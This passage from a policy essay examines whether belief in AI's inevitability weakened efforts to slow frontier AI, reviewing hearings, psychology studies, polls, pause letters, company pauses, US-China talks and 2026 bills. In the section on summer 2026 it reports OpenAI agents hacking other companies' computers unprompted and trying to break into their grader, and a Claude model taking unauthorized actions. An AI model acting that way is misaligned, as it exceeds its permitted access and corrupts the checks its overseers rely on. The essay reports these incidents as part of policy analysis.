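Leach mentions lobbying only in a footnote, as another way for companies to influence the law, but lobbying could explain the outcome without a belief in inevitability. Dick Durbin, the committee's chair, said in May 2023 that he could not remember large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. But *Time* reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released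 powerful AI would be disastrous. Altman expected AGI both when he proposed licences and when he opposed them, so that expectation cannot explain the change.

Fear of China is hard to separate from belief in inevitability. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party values. At the July hearing, Hawley talked about how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips. Russell, who had visited Chinese laboratories the month before, told the senators that people had slightly overstated the threat and that Chinese developers were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. A senator who accepted this in 2023 had less reason to think that a short American pause would let China take the lead, although Russell's description no longer fits Chinese AI.

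Researchers could study how much the belief itself mattered by interviewing legislators and their staff, or by comparing the votes of members who thought AI could be slowed with those of similar members who did not. They could also study what happened when legislators changed their minds. Leach's quotations would help researchers decide what to ask, but they are not enough to show how much the belief mattered.

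### Whether people come to like what they expect

Calling AI inevitable could weaken opposition to it, even without any argument in its favour, if people learn to like whatever they think is coming. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested this idea on politics in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*. In the week before the 2000 presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each survey began with one of five invented expert forecasts, which ranged from Al Gore winning by eight percentage points to George W. Bush winning by eight. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be on a scale from 1 to 9.

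Republicans rated Bush lower when he was forecast to lose, and they rated Gore higher when he was forecast to win. Democrats also rated Gore lower when he was forecast to lose. Their ratings of Bush rose a little when he was forecast to win, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no clear effect. Kay and colleagues think this is because people have no need to make peace with a result they don't care about.

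These effects were small compared with the effect of party loyalty. The published test statistics imply that party explained about 42 per cent of the variation in ratings of a Bush presidency and the forecast about 4 per cent, with each figure excluding the variation due to the other factor. A Democrat who expected Bush to win disliked the prospect somewhat less but still preferred Gore.

The forecast also told people how popular each candidate was, so they may have been following the crowd. Kay and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was either very large or very small, and could be a rise or a cut. The students rated how desirable it was on a 15-point scale. They rated a very large change, even a rise, as more desirable the more likely it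 seemed, but likelihood made no difference when the change was very small. Students always preferred cuts to rises, so those who expected a large rise had not come to want it.

In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin studied how people responded when three expected changes took effect: San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, a smoking ban in Ontario, and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case, people played up the good side of the new situation more in the days just after it began than in the days just before. They already knew it was coming, so its arrival had an effect beyond that of expecting it.

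Kay and colleagues found an effect when the subject mattered to people, as AI does to many. But their experiments concerned one election and one university's fees, and people answered within minutes of reading a forecast. Workers who hear for years that a machine will take their jobs may respond differently. Kay and colleagues also mention theories that predict the opposite, such as reactance, in which people value something more when they are about to lose it. Laurin's results could also help opponents of AI, because two of her three cases were restrictions. If voters come to support a rule once it is in force, a limit on AI could become more popular after Congress passed it.

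No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people that advanced AI is inevitable makes them like it more or oppose it less. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes fairly close. This experiment tests which AI rules people prefer by varying whether a proposal favours safety or innovation, whether governments or companies write the rules, and whether the rules apply nationally or internationally. It does not vary whether AI seems stoppable. Researchers could adapt the tuition experiment by giving people different forecasts for AGI, then asking whether they want it and whether they would support a law to delay it.

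### What the public wants and thinks possible

Most Americans already wanted AI to slow down when the hearings began. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, published a YouGov poll in which 72 per cent of voters preferred slower development and 8 per cent preferred faster. Between May and July that year, another survey asked 1,099 Americans about slowing AI and banning some advanced systems. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used it to study how support for these policies depended on trust and on how risky people thought AI was. It did not examine whether support also depended on people thinking that anyone could slow AI.

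In November, Teslo (2026) reported in *Building an unpopular world* on a poll of slightly more than 2,000 American adults, 58 per cent of whom said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. The firm Blue Rose Research also asked about futures that AI companies describe as successes. Twenty per cent welcomed a world without work, 65 per cent rejected it and the rest were unsure. Sixty-eight per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. Most Americans therefore do not want an AI-dominated future, even if it goes as its builders hope.

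These answers suggest that years of hearing about AI's inevitability have not made most Americans like the idea. Either many people don't believe AI is inevitable, or believing it has only a small effect on what they want, as it did in Kay and colleagues' experiments. The poll results Teslo reports don't show which explanation is right, because they don't include a question about whether anyone could stop AI.

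The button also makes stopping AI look easier than it would be. It works at once, costs nothing and presumably stops China too. A real law would take years to negotiate, might raise prices or put some people out of work, and could fail if other countries ignored it. Support for such a law could be well below 58 per cent. It could also be higher, since some people who would not stop AI altogether might accept a limit on the largest training runs.

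Recent polls give much less evidence about what people think is possible. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that more than half of American adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and that more than half wanted more control. This concerns personal choice, and someone may feel unable to avoid AI at work while believing that Congress could regulate it. Pollsters could ask the same people whether they want AI slowed and whether they think governments could slow it. If those who want it slowed but think it impossible are also less likely to contact a senator or vote on the issue, belief in inevitability is weakening the opposition without changing what people want.

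## Attempts to slow frontier AI, from the 2023 pause letter to late 2026

Since 2023, scientists, company heads and legislators have tried to slow frontier AI. Their attempts are the most direct test of whether people can change its course. For each one, it matters both whether any developer held back and whether more capable AI arrived later as a result, because a company can stop training for weeks without delaying the technology if its rivals carry on.

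### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk.

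No leading developer paused, and within months Musk announced his own AI company. The letter gave each developer a reason to want everyone to stop but no assurance that its rivals would. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models could not yet act as agents or deceive people in any serious way, he argued, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about research, but governments could have used the six months to write rules.

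The institute's statement of October 2025 called instead for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The ban had no end date and did not restrict ordinary AI. More than 100,000 people signed within months, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. No government with a leading AI industry adopted the ban. The statement showed that people who agree on little else can support such a ban, although signing required no sacrifice from them.

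### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to stopping the training of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, as the AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. A month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

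Anthropic argues that pausing alone would achieve little. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports the company's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public debate that is missing. The evidence on how closely AI companies follow one another supports this. But a promise to pause can also reassure rivals. A developer that would hold back if others did needs some sign that they will, and Anthropic had just removed one such sign by withdrawing its promise.

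### Restraint by one company and restraint by many

In March 2026, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which describes what developers can do alone and what they can only do together. He works at Anthropic but expressed his own views.

A company that is ahead can "burn a lead", which means that if it is four months ahead, it can spend four months on safety without falling behind. A company can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for others to use. Neither step needs anyone's permission or gives a government new powers. But the extra time for safety lasts only as long as the lead, and a company that drops out leaves the remaining companies to handle the danger.

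Collective restraint applies to rivals too. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about national laws, because a regulator can stop an AI project without running one, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. A company would have to show the regulator that its next model was safe before training or releasing it. Companies could still compete and keep their secrets from one another.

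This becomes much harder between countries. An international body would need to see how an American model worked to judge whether it was safe. If some of the body's staff were Chinese, American officials would assume the methods had leaked and that a secret Chinese project might use them.

Inspectors would also have trouble finding research that needs few chips. Carlsmith calculates that if methods keep improving at their recent rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He doubts that an international pause could last for decades, but thinks one could hold for at least a few years. He also thinks those years would be the most valuable for safety research.

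| Form of restraint | What it requires | What limits it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company slows while ahead | Its own decision | The length of its lead | Lost sales and a smaller lead |
| One company drops out | Its own decision | Its rivals continue | Less influence over frontier AI |
| A national law | A legislature and a regulator | Developers abroad | Ground lost to foreign rivals |
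| An international agreement | The United States and China, and inspections | Secret research | Great power for whoever enforces it |

### The summer of 2026

In June, Anthropic published a report warning that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) says the report called on the world's leading laboratories to slow down or pause temporarily. The Fudan paper adds that days earlier, Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

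Then a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the system that was grading their work. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*. Anthropic also had incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

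Anthropic paused within six months of abandoning its promise to do so. It and a competitor each stopped some of their most valuable work without waiting for the other to agree, which counts against the idea that competition makes any halt impossible. But both stopped after embarrassing failures, and both resumed within a few weeks.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He also thought that a group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but was more capable could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

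His plan has three parts:

- Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators and give them nearly the access of an employee, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
- The United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify it.

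Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, but he did not propose that they stop training. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they supported a coordinated slowdown, according to Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026), in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*. More than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement supporting one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, describes Hassabis as the most cautious of the supporters and doubts the proposal was ever likely to succeed.

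The heads of four competing companies had publicly endorsed a slowdown, something none of them would do in 2023. Each asked for one that would also bind the others, so their support required little of them until someone organized such a slowdown.

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race and writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and wants governments to change what companies can profit from. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares, so a slowdown might have protected its position. His suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't an argument against Amodei's first step, which would let outsiders check Anthropic's conduct.

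### The White House's objections

President Trump responded the next day, while travelling in Ireland. Romoser and colleagues quote him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). By 14 September he was denying that he had played down the danger, ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

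His adviser David Sacks had made a different objection in August, saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, which Americans associate with long queues. Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Delay is still a real concern, because a slow regulator can hold up safe models as well as dangerous ones.

The proposal also met resistance abroad. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy to contain China, while European governments ruled out halting AI. Trump and the Chinese press each thought a slowdown would help the other side. They could not both be right if the slowdown applied equally to both countries, but each side could reasonably fear that the other would cheat.

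Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, concluded that neither major safety legislation nor global cooperation was likely until something went badly wrong. That was a sensible reading of the politics in mid-September, but within three months both had advanced further than she expected.

### An antitrust suit

On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the company heads' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to produce less, because customers then pay more for worse products. An AI slowdown could harm chatbot subscribers in the same way, even if its purpose was safety.

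The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement. Similar statements by several executives, or slowdowns at several companies, aren't enough, since each may have decided alone. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the details that would make a joint slowdown work. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

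This obstacle comes from a law that Congress can change. Congress could pass an exemption or require all the companies to slow down, in which case they would not need an agreement among themselves.

### Talks between the United States and China

Later in September, Chinese leader Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Xi's position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". Yet after the visit the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

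The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and according to the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must be involved in any military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

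None of this limits what either country may build. A hotline could still keep them from mistaking an accident for an attack, and governments would have to start with regular talks if they wanted to go further. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons nine years later, but governments may not have that long with AI.

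### The midterm elections

In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. According to an analysis in Transformer, the issue of AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups favouring safety did well.

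According to the same analysis, strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. The election made a law easier to pass for many reasons unrelated to AI, as the 1832 electoral reform did for British abolitionists.

### The six-week training delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable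 to projects such as alignment.

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, and its share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise suggests that investors didn't regard the delay as a disaster, but it doesn't show that they liked it, because many things move a share price in a day.

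The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Eli Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

In the group's model, AI research is a loop. People, AI systems and computing power produce better methods. Better methods and more chips produce more capable AI systems, which do more of the research. To test a policy, the forecasters change one part of the loop and see how much later the simulated AI reaches a given milestone. They repeat this under many different assumptions and report the middle result, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

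A six-week delay shrinks to a few days because Anthropic's other research continues. When the training run starts in January, it can use whatever researchers have learned since November. The main loss is that they must work for six weeks longer without the new model's help. A much simpler calculation than the group's shows the effect. If the delay lasts D days, and the new model would make research s times as fast, then

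Days lost = D × (1 − 1/s)

If a new model made research 5 to 8 per cent faster, a 42-day delay in using it would set research back by 2 to 3 days. If the model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set it back by 21 days. Delays therefore matter more as AI does more of the research.

This is also why another of Amodei's measures impressed the forecasters more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days at first. The forecasters estimated what such waiting periods would achieve if companies kept to them the whole time AI was taking over AI research.

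| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office and professional work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The forecasters generously assumed that the longer waiting period would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. A company could weaken the rule by calling a new model a minor update. Lifland also thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low.

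Amodei and the forecasters were measuring different things. Six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead and still hardly change the date when somebody builds a dangerous system. If that date was two years away, moving it by three days would be a contingency of about 0.004 on the measure MacAskill and his colleagues proposed. The delay is good evidence that a leading company can choose to hold back, and that such a choice by itself changes very little.

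The bigger dispute is over what to do next. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and believes the risks can become very small with the right choices. The AI Futures Project thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

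Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field so that others copy its safety practices also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices far too weak for superintelligence.

### The three federal proposals

In June, a draft bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In October, a bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the Trahan and Obernolte bill and thought it might even make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. Six weeks later, Amodei called for mandatory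 testing, speed limits and a government power to block models, so either the company's position had changed or the leaked bill had never reflected it.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stricter state laws.

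| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Companies need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
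| Direct limits on the pace of progress | Yes | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline on 19 November, and its sponsors have since published a discussion draft. The act would let the government's AI testing centre require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or the resources they put into frontier models, such as computing power. The centre could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people.

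The government could issue emergency orders to halt a project almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it on the first day of the new session, those provisions would take effect in July 2028. In September Amodei was worried about what agents might be able to do in 6 to 12 months.

None of the three is law, and the Senate framework of 2023 shows how easily such a proposal can fail. But since September the administration has also published an accord on superintelligence that recommends outside evaluators, and has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The president had dismissed the warnings as things that "won't happen", but within three months he was imposing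 some of the checks that the people giving those warnings had asked for. These checks may stop a particular model from being released, but they don't yet slow the research behind it.

### The case against slowing down

People who expect AI to cure diseases have a strong reason to dislike delay. Amodei's father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Carlsmith describes a calculation by Nick Bostrom from 2026 that makes this argument precise. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If safe superintelligence would put an end to such deaths, then for people alive today a year's delay is worthwhile only if

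Fall in the chance that superintelligence kills everyone > 0.75 percentage points

People would gain by waiting a year if safety research cut that chance from 20 to 18 per cent, but they would lose by waiting another year if it then fell only to 17.5. The size of the danger matters less than how fast research reduces it, so Bostrom concludes that people alive today would benefit from a few years' delay at most, even if the initial danger was very high.

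The result depends heavily on assuming that superintelligence would abolish death. If it only halved the death rate, the threshold would fall to about 0.38 points. Carlsmith also objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. For humanity as a whole, he compares the benefit of waiting with the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilization in the meantime. He puts that chance at roughly 0.1 per cent a year, so a much smaller gain in safety would justify waiting. But he warns campaigners against demanding proof that AI is safe, because waiting for it could do more harm than good.

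Another objection is that a pause would help rivals. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if the United States alone slowed for longer than that, it would probably lose its lead. Carlsmith thinks campaigners for AI safety have been too quick to dismiss the danger that an authoritarian government could use AI to make its power permanent. This objection is strong against a long unilateral pause, but much weaker against a delay of a few weeks or talks with China. Amodei hopes limits on chip exports will give American companies more time to be careful.

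Slowing AI could also give too much power to whoever enforces the slowdown. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the AI research group fast.ai, argued that strict licensing would leave the most powerful models to governments and a few large companies, and recommended openness instead. Since then, AI agents have broken into other companies' computers, which makes unrestricted release harder to defend. But an official who can block a model can still use that power to punish a company for its politics. Amodei therefore wants such decisions to follow a defined procedure, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

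Carlsmith worries less about national regulators, who need not control any AI themselves, than about an international project that both made the rules and built the most advanced systems. Governments could divide such a project's powers among several bodies and make those powers expire unless renewed. But leaving AI unregulated also concentrates power in the few companies that can afford to build it.

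Finally, a general limit would hold back useful AI along with the dangerous kind. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes limiting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encouraging the most helpful ones. That would reduce the harm from delay if regulators could separate the two. Separating them will be difficult, because a model that is good at programming and mathematics is useful to a hospital or an engineering firm and also to anyone trying to build a better model. A rule about how companies use their models, such as Amodei's waiting period, avoids some of this difficulty, because a company could sell a new model to hospitals while waiting to use it for its own research.
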